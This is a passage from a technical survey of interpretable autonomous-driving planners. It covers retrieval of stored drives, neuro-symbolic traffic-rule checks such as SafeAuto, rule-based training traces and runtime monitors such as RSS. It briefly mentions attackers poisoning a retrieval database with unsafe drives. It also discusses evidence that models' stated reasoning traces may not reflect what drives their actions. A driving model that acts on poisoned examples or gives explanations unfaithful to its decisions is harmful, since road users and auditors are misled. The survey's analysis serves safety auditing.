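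The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) calls the system experimental but describes language models as promising for interpretable legal advice. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea to Chinese law and 5,897 driving scenarios. It reports improvements of 29.1% in matching laws to scenarios and 38.2% in the accuracy of the prohibitions derived from them.

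### Swapping the stored drives

*PersonaDrive* (2026) provides the best test of whether retrieved drives affect a car's motion. Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues asked 15 people to drive routes in the CARLA simulator once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively, and stored each style's recordings in a separate index. A version of SimLingo then retrieved the two most similar moments from one index, each with images, a commentary and the waypoints the person drove next. The model received no style label, so swapping the index changed only the retrieved drives.

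On one route, the car came up behind a cyclist. With the aggressive index, it moved into the oncoming lane and overtook at almost 19 metres per second, whereas with the conservative index it stayed behind the cyclist at 1 to 3 metres per second until the lane was clear. That is only one pair of runs, but mean speed over all of Bench2Drive was also higher with the aggressive index, at 6.05 metres per second compared with 5.05 with the conservative one, a difference of about 20%. The human drivers had gone 79% faster under the aggressive instruction, though on different routes, so the model seems to follow its examples only partly.

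Retrieval also improved the driving. With an index of drives by a rule-based expert, the model scored 88.95 on Bench2Drive, compared with 85.07 for the original SimLingo. Srewa and colleagues gave SimLingo the same extra training without retrieval, and it scored 85.08. The extra training alone therefore does not explain the gain, although this control was evaluated only once.

Surprisingly, retrieving a single drive lowered the score to 81.55, but retrieving three or four did not lower it. Training had always supplied two drives, so all three settings differed from training, and that difference alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

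Srewa and colleagues did not compare similar drives with randomly chosen ones. *VLADriver-RAG* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing two ways of searching. The system scored 85.14 without retrieval, 86.65 when it retrieved scenes that looked similar, and 89.12 when it matched scenes by their structure. For the structural search, it converts each scene into a graph in which vehicles, lights, signs and lanes are points, and relations such as "is ahead of" are links. Two pictures of the same junction may look almost identical even though the light is red in one and green in the other, which calls for opposite actions. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) also argues for searching by physical structure rather than by image and language features.

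The choice of stored drives therefore matters, at least in simulation, but the benefit may be smaller in other designs. In *KEPT* (2025), retrieving two scenes reduced the open-loop error only from 0.73 to 0.70 metres, and retrieving more increased the error again.

An engineer can list the retrieved drives without knowing which information from them the model used. Zhao and colleagues' planner receives ten retrieved cases as learned vectors, which an engineer can't interpret even after looking up the cases. In PersonaDrive, the effect could come entirely from the old waypoints and not from the commentary. Swapping the commentaries while keeping the waypoints would test whether the stated reasons matter.

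*RealDrive* (2025) warns that if the retrieval database contains unsafe drives, by accident or because an attacker put them there, the planner may produce similar ones. It recommends filtering the database and auditing the influence of retrieved drives while the car is in use. An imitation-trained planner can also learn from unsafe drives, but deleting them from a database is much easier than removing their effect from a trained network.

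### From camera image to predicate

Retrieved drives can make an action more or less likely, but they can't rule it out. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), developed partly at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, combines retrieval with an explicit check against traffic rules. It is a neuro-symbolic system, in which neural networks supply facts and proposals and the system evaluates them with a set of logical formulas.

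The facts are predicates, each true or false of the current scene. An image detector looks for traffic lights and signs and sets predicates such as SolidRedLight and StopSign. Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on a dataset drawn from about 23 minutes of driving in San Diego. GPT-4o converts the car's recent motion into further predicates, such as "has been slowing down". For tests on DriveLM, a map also supplies lane-marking types.

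Meanwhile, a multimodal language model processes the scene and proposes an action in words, such as "The car is slowing down to stop". On BDD-X, GPT-4o translates this sentence into action predicates. On DriveLM, where the model chooses from fixed answers, a lookup table translates the answer.

The rules come from the California Driver Handbook. GPT-4o rewrote its passages in the form "When [conditions], you should or should not [action]" and then converted them into logic. So the rules are also partly the work of a language model, but people can read and correct them before the car drives.

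### Weighing rules against the model's proposal

SafeAuto combines the predicates in a Markov logic network, a set of logical formulas in which each formula has a weight. A higher weight makes breaking that formula less likely, but not impossible. If $\mathbf{X}$ is one complete assignment of true and false to all the predicates, its probability is

$$P(\mathbf{X})=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\,n_f(\mathbf{X})\Big)$$

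Here $w_f$ is the weight of formula $f$, and $n_f(\mathbf{X})$ counts the ways the formula holds. For a single scene, the count is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The network holds the observed facts fixed, adds up the weights of the true formulas for each possible action and selects the action with the highest probability.

Take two formulas with invented weights. "If the light is red, do not accelerate" has weight 3, and "If the model proposes an action, take it" has weight 1. Suppose the car can only accelerate or stop, and the model proposes to accelerate:

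| Detector's output | Action | Red-light rule | Model's proposal | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Accelerate | Broken | Followed | 1 | 0.12 |
| Red light | Stop | Kept | Not followed | 3 | 0.88 |
| No red light | Accelerate | Kept | Followed | 4 | 0.73 |
| No red light | Stop | Kept | Not followed | 3 | 0.27 |

If the detector reports the red light, the probability of stopping is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or 0.88, and the network overrides the model. If the detector misses the light, the probability of accelerating is 0.73. The rule still counts as satisfied, because an "if A, then B" formula is true whenever A is false. It therefore adds 3 to both totals and no longer affects the choice.

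Anyone with a calculator can check every line of this table, which is impossible for the computation inside an end-to-end model. But the first column contains a neural network's predictions, and the logic cannot check them. In the second half of the table, the record would show no rule broken while the car accelerated through a red light. Investigators would have to compare the predicates with the camera images to find the fault, though they would know which predicate to look at first.

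The same dependence arises when developers use rules as a training signal. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model also extracts the predicates.

### What the rules leave out

SafeAuto's formulas are short enough to read in full, and reading them turns up problems that its test scores don't reveal. The paper introduces the method with the rule "red light implies stop", but the formula it uses for BDD-X is

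$$\text{SolidRedLight}\Rightarrow\neg\text{Accelerate}\wedge\neg\text{LeftPass}\wedge\neg\text{Yield}$$

At a red light, this forbids accelerating, overtaking on the left and yielding, but not driving through at a constant speed. If the worked example also included "keep speed", with the same invented weights and the light correctly detected, and the model proposed it, keeping speed would get a probability of 0.72 and stopping 0.27. The DriveLM version is weaker still, since at a red light it forbids only driving fast. Plan A, which rolls over the stop line at about 3 metres per second, would probably pass.

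The predicates cover lights, signs, lane markings and the car's own motion, but not pedestrians or other vehicles, so the logic cannot represent the pedestrian at the kerb. The red-light predicate also applies to the whole scene rather than to a single lane, so a round red light for the neighbouring lane could keep a car from accelerating even though its own light is green.

Some of the formulas encode the shortcuts of imitation learning. Of the 35 formulas for BDD-X, 16 favour the action the model proposes, ten concern lights and signs, and nine concern the car's recent motion. One of those nine amounts to "If the car has been stationary, slow down or stop," which encodes Codevilla and colleagues' inertia problem as a rule. No formula favours going when the light turns green, so moving off depends on the model's proposal outweighing the rule that favours staying put.

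Zhang and colleagues learn the weights from recorded drives and simulated combinations of facts, so human driving partly determines how much each rule counts. Researchers needed experiments to uncover the inertia problem in a neural planner, but here an engineer can find it by reading the list of formulas, then delete the formula responsible or lower its weight.

### The override and its explanation

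If the network's choice contradicts the model's proposal, SafeAuto prompts the model again. On BDD-X, it adds an instruction such as "The ego vehicle should stop" to the question. On DriveLM, it removes the answers that conflict with the logic and has the model choose from the rest. The model produces speeds or waypoints later in the same conversation, so the corrected action can influence them.

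On BDD-X, the override is therefore only a request to a language model. The logic check covers the proposed action in words but not the resulting numbers. A model could change its answer to "The car is stopping" and still predict an increase in speed, a mismatch like those Manalu and colleagues found in driving VLAs.

The override also makes the model's own explanation less reliable. On BDD-X, the next question is why the car is taking this action. If the logic has just changed "accelerate" to "stop", the true explanation is the red-light predicate and the weight of its rule. But the added instruction to stop includes no reason, so the model has to supply one from the images. It may correctly name the light, or it may name a stationary car ahead. The logic's record would better explain why the decision changed.

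### Putting predicates in the search index

SafeAuto also retrieves similar drives, two per scene on BDD-X and one on DriveLM. Its search combines embeddings of the video, the recent motion and the predicates from the logic check. Zhang and colleagues train the combination so that scenes with similar human descriptions end up close together, as in RAG-Driver.

Without retrieval, the base model named the right action on BDD-X 61.8% of the time. Retrieval by video and motion alone did not help (59.9%), but adding the predicates to the index raised the figure to 91.0%.

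Zhang and colleagues suggest that relevant drives are easier to find with yes-or-no facts because these are less noisy than video features. That is plausible, but eight of the 20 predicates describe the car's own recent motion. The BDD-X question asks what the car is doing, so a retrieved drive in which another car was also slowing down may supply the answer regardless of the traffic light. Removing those eight predicates and keeping the ones for lights and signs would show how much of the gain comes from recognising the traffic situation.

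### How much retrieval and logic contributed

SafeAuto did much better than DriveLM-Agent, an earlier language-model planner, on the DriveLM test. It chose the right combination of speed and steering in 74.6% of cases, compared with 61.6% for DriveLM-Agent, and its trajectory error was 0.84 metres, compared with 1.51. On BDD-X, its descriptions of the car's actions were closer to human wording than RAG-Driver's (a CIDEr score of 337.4 against 260.8), but its explanations of the reasons for those actions were less close (96.0 against 109.1).

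Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Besides retrieval and logic, SafeAuto has a training loss for numbers written as text, which penalises a wrong digit less if it is close to the right one:

| Version | Right action, BDD-X | Rule violations, BDD-X | Right behaviour, DriveLM | Rule violations, DriveLM | ADE, DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8% | 11.64% | 60.6% | 1.03% | 0.86 m |
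| + number loss | 61.9% | 8.44% | 63.2% | 1.46% | 0.85 m |
| + number loss and retrieval | 91.0% | 5.90% | 74.0% | 1.03% | 0.84 m |
| + number loss, retrieval and logic | 92.2% | 4.50% | 74.6% | 0.75% | 0.84 m |

SafeAuto's base model already has an error of 0.86 metres, compared with 1.51 for DriveLM-Agent, so retrieval and logic account for almost none of the advantage. SafeAuto's input on DriveLM includes the car's positions over the previous three seconds. DriveLM's real scenes come from nuScenes, where Ego-MLP did well using the car's own state and no images.

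Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in choosing actions. With retrieval, the logic check adds 1.2 percentage points on BDD-X and 0.6 on DriveLM, or about four of the 685 DriveLM test conversations. Without retrieval, it adds 1.0 point on BDD-X and 3.7 on DriveLM, where accuracy rises from 63.2% to 66.9%.

The logic check is mainly meant to prevent violations, and it reduced them by about a quarter on both datasets. On BDD-X, that is roughly 30 cases if the rate covers all 2,123 test conversations. On DriveLM, the same calculation gives about two cases, too few to support a general conclusion. Retrieval, which contains no rules, had already prevented more violations on BDD-X than the logic check did.

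The system still breaks rules in 4.5% of cases despite its rule check. This may be because the rules have finite weights, so a strong enough combination of other formulas can outweigh them. The model may also not follow the added instruction. Some violations may be harmless, for example if the detected red light applies to another lane. The violation rate of the human drivers in the same recordings would help to show how many of these cases are real mistakes.

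The logic can also make decisions worse if it has too few facts. When Zhang and colleagues gave the network only the five most common environmental predicates, accuracy on BDD-X was 87.8%, below the model's 91.0% without logic. With ten predicates, accuracy rose to 92.1%. Without the model's proposals, the network chose the right action only 49.9% of the time, so in practice it corrects a neural planner rather than replacing one. Zhang and colleagues name better predicate extraction as a goal for future work.

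All of SafeAuto's results come from open-loop tests on recorded drives. Adding the logic check left the average trajectory error unchanged on DriveLM, with or without retrieval. The overrides may still have changed the planned motion in a few important cases, too few to affect the average. Researchers could test this by taking the cases in which the logic changed "accelerate" to "stop" and measuring whether the planned speed fell to zero before the line.

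## Building traffic rules into training and planning

SafeAuto applies its rules to an action that a language model has already proposed. Three systems from 2026 use rules at other points. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* trains a driving VLA on the recorded decisions of rule-based planners. Dagda and colleagues use parts of the UK Highway Code to score a model's actions during RL post-training. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026), a logic solver chooses a manoeuvre before a neural network plans the path. Only this last system derives a decision from rules while the car is driving.

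### From a traffic law to a formula

Lawmakers wrote traffic rules for people, who can fill in what the text leaves open. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes the rules as "fuzzy and not well defined" and translates a set of rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually".

German law, for example, requires drivers generally to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a way of verifying a language model's driving decisions, expresses this rule in temporal logic. In outline, the formula is

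$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{precedes}(o,e)\Rightarrow \Delta s> d_{\text{safe}}(v_e,v_o)\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $e$ is the ego vehicle, $o$ is the vehicle ahead, and $\Delta s$ is the gap between them. The threshold $d_{\text{safe}}$ replaces the vague words "far enough" with a number that depends on both speeds. Simple physics gives one version of it:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v_e t_d+\frac{v_e^2}{2b_e}-\frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

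Here $t_d$ is the ego vehicle's reaction time, and $b_e$ and $b_o$ are how hard the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead can brake. Suppose both travel at 8 metres per second, the ego vehicle reacts after one second, and it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead brakes equally hard, the safe gap is 8 metres. If it brakes twice as hard, the safe gap is 12 metres. The law doesn't specify which assumption to use, so the programmer has to choose.

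The word "generally" is harder to formalise, because it allows exceptions without listing them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) uses two formulas. The first is so strict that any car satisfying it has certainly obeyed the law. The second detects only definite violations, so it applies only if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the car is moving faster than 10 metres per second. A car at 8 metres per second could follow another very closely without triggering the second formula, but this wouldn't prove that it was driving legally. Cases that neither formula settles still need human judgement.

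The Highway Code has a similar rule, Rule 126, which Dagda and colleagues formalised differently. They multiply a normal stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and the vehicle. If a wet road doubles the distance and fog raises it by half, the required distance on a wet, foggy road is only doubled. Because the formula is written down, a safety engineer can argue for multiplying the factors together instead. An imitation-trained planner also learns some following distance for wet, foggy roads, but not as a formula that anyone can read.

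Programmers can also leave a vague term undefined and rely on the perception system to judge whether it applies. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. Rule 226 requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", and suggests 100 metres as a rough guide. Their version uses a single predicate, visibilitySeriouslyReduced, and doesn't specify a distance. The car has to decide whether the predicate is true before it consults the rules. Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the duty to be considerate to other road users is an instruction the car has no clear way to carry out.

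### Defaults, exceptions and missing evidence

Much earlier work on logic in driving uses answer set programming. A programmer lists facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them all. This suits traffic law because a rule can hold by default and give way to exceptions. (SafeAuto's template for extracting rules also has a place for exceptions, beginning with "unless".)

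Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, used the method to make driving decisions from 35 rules. In simplified form, their rules for accelerating are:

```
accelerate :- reason_to_accelerate, not blocked.
blocked    :- red_light.
blocked    :- above_speed_limit.
blocked    :- not lane_clear.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means that the solver can't prove the statement that follows. If the car has a reason to accelerate, it does so unless the solver can prove that something blocks it.

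For each decision, the system prints a proof tree, which lists the rules it used and the facts behind them. In one example, the car changes lane because it has to merge left and the left lane is clear. The tree also shows that the solver concluded the lane was clear because it had "no evidence" of a car, bicycle or pedestrian there. The system would produce the same proof if its detector missed a cyclist. An investigator could find the faulty step quickly, but this kind of logic permits more actions when a detection is missing, which is dangerous in a car.

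Kothawade and colleagues write that, in theory, their system "will never make a wrong decision" if its rules and inputs are correct. They tested it on real street scenes labelled by hand, so they largely assumed correct inputs. Decisions in city scenes took 0.41 seconds on average and up to 0.87.

Their work followed that of Karimi and Duggirala, who in 2020 encoded California's rules for junctions without signals as answer set programs, to verify the behaviour of autonomous vehicles rather than to drive them. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026) extended the idea to several cars that share observations through a roadside computer, which applies 152 rules from the California handbook. In ten simulated scenarios, there were no collisions when the cars sent the observations most relevant to the rules, and 16 when they spread the same transmission budget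 evenly. Both tests used the same rules, so the difference came from which observations the computer received.

### Recording how a rule-based planner decides

Unlike the after-the-fact explanations that most driving VLAs learn from, the traces in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* come from rule-based planners as they make their decisions.

The team ran three such planners in simulation. One adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from whatever is ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third generates several candidate paths, removes unsafe ones and scores the rest. For each of 59 kinds of scenario, the team picked the planner that drove best. A program then turned the planner's internal record into a four-part text covering the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision. The dataset has 77,558 examples from 520 scenarios. The team used it to train Qwen3.5-4B,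 a general-purpose vision-language model, to write the text and then ten waypoints covering five seconds.

All versions in the table learned from the same paths. They differ only in the text that came before the waypoints. ADE covers the first three seconds, and a miss is a path whose error exceeds a set threshold:

| Text before the path | ADE, three cameras | Misses | ADE, eight cameras | Misses |
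|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.3% | 0.54 m | 10.1% |
| Concise trace | 0.28 m | 6.9% | 0.27 m | 6.5% |
| Detailed trace | 0.26 m | 6.4% | 0.26 m | 6.0% |

These gains are large, but the paper's red-light example suggests that they may have little to do with understanding the light, because the car's forward positions can be calculated from the accelerations in the concise trace. In the example, the car is moving at 4.34 metres per second and the light is 11.6 metres away. The trace gives an acceleration for every half second, starting with −0.28 metres per second squared. At its current speed, the car covers 2.17 metres in the first half second, which is the first waypoint. Its speed then falls by 0.14 to 4.20 metres per second, so it covers another 2.10 metres and reaches the second waypoint at 4.27 metres. Continuing this calculation reproduces the forward position of all ten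 waypoints to within about a centimetre.

The trace therefore contains nearly the whole answer, given as accelerations that the model only has to convert into positions. Writing the accelerations first could improve accuracy even if the words "red light" contributed nothing. Training a version on the accelerations alone would show how much the stated reasons add. In Alpamayo-R1's experiments, about half of the gain on hard clips appeared when the model only named its movements.

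The error in the table is also the distance from the rule-based planner's path, not a human's, so a low error means that the network imitates the planner well, but the planner itself may drive badly. The best planner for waiting while a pedestrian crosses scored only 0.53 out of 1 on the team's closed-loop measure, although the team discarded any run that ended in a collision or left the road. The team tested the trained network only in open-loop simulation.

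### Faithful to the planner, or to the network?

The paper describes its traces as tied to the motion "by construction", which is true of the rule-based planner. It braked because the 11.6-metre gap was shorter than the 12.9 metres its formula required, and the trace records that comparison.

The network doesn't run that formula. In the red-light example, its input already shows the car slowing from 6.1 to 4.3 metres per second over two seconds, so it could continue that braking and copy the planner's reason.

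The strongest evidence that this can happen comes from experiments with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A* computes its answer through those steps, just as a rule-based planner computes its path. Because the steps follow exact rules, a program could check every line the models wrote.

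On mazes like those in training, one model found a valid path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those answers came with a valid trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct answers had valid traces. If driving models behave similarly, their explanations would be least reliable in unusual situations, when investigators especially need them.

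Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training traces, so that each maze came with the search steps for a different maze. A model trained on these found valid paths 83.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained without traces did so 10.0% of the time. So traces can greatly improve performance even when their content has nothing to do with the problem. RL post-training didn't reliably make valid paths come with valid traces either. For a model trained on another type of maze, it raised the share of valid paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

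The maze experiment shows that a network trained on an algorithm's traces doesn't necessarily reason like that algorithm. However, mazes differ from driving, and shuffling the training data doesn't show whether a model trained on correct traces ignores them.

The Neuro-Symbolic Drive paper reports no interventions on the trained model, so it is unknown whether the model's explanations reflect how it chooses trajectories. The paper lists more consistent explanations as a contribution, but its results measure only trajectories. In other driving VLAs, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* found that editing the reasoning mostly had weak effects on the model's actions, and Chembu and colleagues found that paths stayed nearly identical after they inserted contradictory reasons.

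The precise format of these traces would allow a better test. A researcher could change "Red light at 11.6m" to 30 metres, let the model write the rest, and compare the result with the correct new path, which the original planner can calculate. Tests of looser explanations usually have no such correct answer for comparison. Training another version on shuffled traces, as in the maze study, would show whether the accuracy gain depends on the information about the scene in the traces.

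### Scoring actions against the Highway Code

In Dagda and colleagues' system, traffic rules directly affect the car's actions but have little effect on the written reasoning. The model is a small version of Qwen3-VL, another general-purpose vision-language model. It is first trained by imitation on about 20,000 images of a rule-based driver in CARLA. It outputs throttle and steering values, and separately generates text that describes the scene, analyses the situation and states what the car should do.

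During RL post-training, the model samples four actions for each scene. A second vision-language model, which doesn't change during training, extracts predicates such as "the road is wet" from the image. A simple model of the car's motion predicts the result of each action. PyReason, a rule engine, works out which rules apply, and the system checks the predicted motion against three of them: suitable speed, safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

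Each applicable rule gets a score $s_r$ of 1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not. The reward for action $a$ is

$$R(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}s_r(a)+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of applicable rules, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number satisfied, and $a^*$ is the expert's action. Suppose all three rules apply. An action that satisfies them all gets 1.05 before the last term, and one that breaks a single rule gets 0.37. The last term penalises departures from the expert, but changing the throttle by half its range costs only 0.25. The model can therefore learn to overrule the driver it first imitated, which plain imitation learning never rewards.

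This seems to have happened on icy roads. The imitation-trained model kept to a suitable speed in 43.6% of those cases before RL and in all of them after. Dagda and colleagues point out that the expert itself didn't always follow the rules. Across all checks, the pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with the best of three RL methods. The score for following distance improved only from 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1.

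Giving way improved the most, from no compliance to full compliance. But the check only requires the car to begin slowing down. Plan A in the red-light example would pass because it slows down throughout, even though it rolls over the stop line with a pedestrian beside it. None of the three rules separately requires the car to stop at a red light.

The imitation-trained model is also a weak baseline. Its average throttle error was 47% of the full range, and RL reduced this to 19%, probably in part because the reward continued to penalise departures from the expert. Dagda and colleagues don't report how often the expert gave way, so it is unclear whether the model failed to imitate the expert or copied a driver who didn't slow down. More imitation training without the rules would help separate these effects.

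Their test of individual rules raises another doubt. When they removed the giving-way rule from the reward, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%. But giving-way violations also rose to 5.4% when they removed only the speed rule, and to 4.4% when they removed only the distance rule, so much of the effect isn't specific to the giving-way rule. The distance rule had a clearer effect. Violations of it rose from 5.9% to 8.0% when they removed it, and didn't increase when they removed either of the other rules.

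The same vision-language model supplied predicates for training and for the final test, and the paper does not report the model's accuracy. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the test records no violation, so a count of zero violations applies only to the pedestrians it detected.

In the paper, a separate output network calculates the throttle and steering from an action token placed at the end of the input. The model's text explanations come from a different output, so they can't have shaped those values. The reward doesn't depend on the explanations either. After RL, the car might slow down for a pedestrian while the text still recommends keeping speed, and nothing in training would correct the mismatch. Dagda and colleagues report no test of whether the explanations match the driving.

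### Choosing a manoeuvre by logic

Wei and AbdAlmageed's system uses the rules while it drives. Its perception network turns the scene into facts, such as an object's type, distance and speed. A language model, Qwen3, uses these facts to write three to six rules for the current moment. Each rule can suggest a manoeuvre, a target speed and a type (emergency, safety or compliance). Clingo, a solver for answer set programs, combines these suggestions with a fixed set of safety rules and selects one manoeuvre and one speed.

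For the car approaching a red light, the result might be "keep lane, zero speed". This decision then has to become a path. The network converts it into learned numbers that adjust the planner's internal values and the starting speed of a simple motion model. The final path is

$$\tau_{\text{final}}=\tau_{\text{physics}}+\lambda\tanh(\tau_{\text{residual}})$$

where $\tau_{\text{physics}}$ is the path from the motion model and the second term is a limited correction by the neural network.

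The path doesn't have to obey the decision. "Zero speed" is an input that the network may or may not learn to use, much as a driving VLA may or may not use its reasoning trace. An extra training loss also trains the network's features to predict the solver's decision. The decision and the path could therefore agree because both follow from the scene, even if the decision doesn't affect the path. A simple test would be to replace "keep lane, normal speed" with "emergency stop, zero speed" in a trained system and see whether the path changes, but Wei and AbdAlmageed didn't do this.

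They did train versions with and without each component, starting from MomAD, an end-to-end planner, and tested them on nuScenes:

| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.60 m | 0.09% |
| + motion model | 0.58 m | 0.11% |
| + logic | 0.49 m | 0.11% |
| + motion model and logic | 0.48 m | 0.08% |

Adding logic brought the paths much closer to the human driver's but did not by itself reduce collisions. The collision rates are also too close to say much, since each version in the table was trained only once. The result was stronger on a subset of scenes with turns, where the full system's collision rate was 0.07%, compared with 0.32% for MomAD. The solver chose an action other than lane keeping about six times as often in these scenes, which fits the idea that logic helped, but the paper doesn't report results for a version without logic on this subset.

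In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the system scored 50.2, slightly above MomAD's 47.9 but well below ORION's 77.7. The language model takes about a second per frame to write rules, so in this test it updated them every 1.5 seconds, while the Clingo solver made a decision ten times a second. A car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 12 metres between updates. Clingo receives new facts during that time but may have no rule for an unexpected event.

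### When rules conflict

Suppose a police officer waves a car through a red light. One rule requires the car to stop and another requires it to follow the officer's signal. According to Collenette and colleagues, the Highway Code contains an implicit order for such cases: people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Logic-based systems differ in whether they could represent that order. The last column assumes that each system had both rules:

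| System | How it handles conflict | With the officer at the red light |
|---|---|---|
| Collenette and colleagues | Labels each action "must" or "should" and leaves the choice to the car | Returns two "must" actions |
| Kothawade and colleagues | Lets exceptions override defaults | Goes, if someone has written the exception |
| Zhang and colleagues (SafeAuto) | Gives each rule a weight | Follows the rule with more total weight behind it |
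| Dagda and colleagues | Averages all applicable rules equally | Gives both actions the same rule score |
| Wei and AbdAlmageed | Ranks emergency above safety above compliance | Can't separate two compliance rules by rank |

Explicit exceptions are the easiest to audit because each one states which rule takes priority, but someone has to foresee the conflict. Weights always produce an answer, but several minor considerations can together outweigh a serious one. With equal averaging, failing to give way to a pedestrian counts as much as following another car too closely, although the Highway Code gives special protection to people on foot.

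Ranking avoids both problems but can discard a rule that the car could have obeyed. At the red light, Wei and AbdAlmageed's language model might label "stop for the light" as compliance and "slow down for the pedestrian" as safety. If the solver selects the higher-ranked safety suggestion, the car slows down without stopping, even though stopping would have satisfied both, unless one of the fixed safety rules prevents this. Because the language model assigns the labels, a wrong label can change which suggestion the solver selects, even when the solver works perfectly.

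The difference between "must" and "should" in traffic rules also matters. Collenette and colleagues tested a simulated car that obeyed only the "must" rules. It stopped at red lights but turned right across oncoming traffic without leaving the other cars room, and the researchers judged that it would fail a driving test.

### What an auditor can inspect

Dagda and colleagues use a rule engine to train and test their model, but the trained model produces its controls without using the engine. If a car using this system ran a red light, an auditor could read the three rules and apply them to the recorded scene to check whether the car broke them. The rules would not show how the model reached its decision, so the cause would be as hard to find as in an ordinary imitation-trained planner.

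Neuro-Symbolic Drive would leave a detailed trace, but the network would have generated it. The auditor could recalculate the waypoints from the stated accelerations, which is a much stricter check of consistency than comparing a path with the word "stop". They could also run the original rule-based planner on a reconstruction of the scene and compare the two traces. A difference would show that the network had departed from the planner it learned from, but if the traces matched, the auditor would still not know whether the network had used the light or the car's earlier braking.

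Wei and AbdAlmageed's system comes closest to providing a real derivation of its decisions. Given the recorded facts and rules, the auditor could rerun Clingo and check the decision. This could show whether an error came from a missed traffic light, a bad rule, or a path that did not follow a correct decision to stop. The explanation of the manoeuvre would be exact, but a neural network would still turn the manoeuvre into a path.

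The quality of that audit depends on what the car records. Collenette and colleagues assume that a car reports its beliefs honestly, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a reason to doubt that every manufacturer's system will. In Wei and AbdAlmageed's design, the language model writes new rules as the car drives, so an audit also requires a record of the rules for every moment. If the car stored only the final decision, an auditor who had the model generate the rules again might get a different set.

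## Checking decisions while the car drives

A runtime monitor checks each decision while the car is driving, so it can raise an alarm or hand control to a simpler backup system before the car carries out a bad plan. Some monitors compare the planned trajectory with rules defined outside the model. These monitors need no explanation from the model, so they work equally well on one trained by imitation. Others compare the trajectory with the model's own reasoning trace, which is possible only if the model produces one.

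### Keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a well-known set of outside rules, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2017. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\max\!\Big(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ until it responds, then brakes at only a comfortable rate $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$.

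Suppose both cars travel at 8 metres per second, the response time is one second, $a$ is 2 metres per second squared, $b_r$ is 4 and $b_f$ is 8. The rear car covers 9 metres before it responds. It is then moving at 10 metres per second and needs another 12.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 4 metres, so the safe distance is 9 + 12.5 − 4 = 17.5 metres. The simpler formula given earlier for German law, which assumes that the rear car holds its speed until it brakes, gives 12 metres.

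*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that the car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits while the gap is long enough. If the gap becomes too short, the car must make a "proper response", which here means braking within the response time. A monitor can therefore leave the planner alone most of the time and override it only when the gap is unsafe. Because the rule assumes the worst case, the monitor doesn't have to estimate what other road users intend, an advantage that *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out.

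*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives a proof that a car obeying this rule won't hit the car in front, and sets out the principle that the car isn't responsible if another vehicle cuts in recklessly. The proof holds only if the assumed limits are right, and these depend on traffic law, local custom and the vehicle. If the front car can brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance in the example falls to 13.5 metres.

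The emergency brake that repeatedly stopped Motional's test car for a cyclist was also an outside check, and it worked without any information about why the planner chose a dangerous path.

### Rules about the whole scene

To check rules that don't depend on following distance, such as stopping at a red light, a monitor can use a scene graph, like those VLADriver-RAG uses to find similar drives. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) proposes writing each requirement as a pattern and comparing it with the graph of the current scene, which gives a result of true or false.

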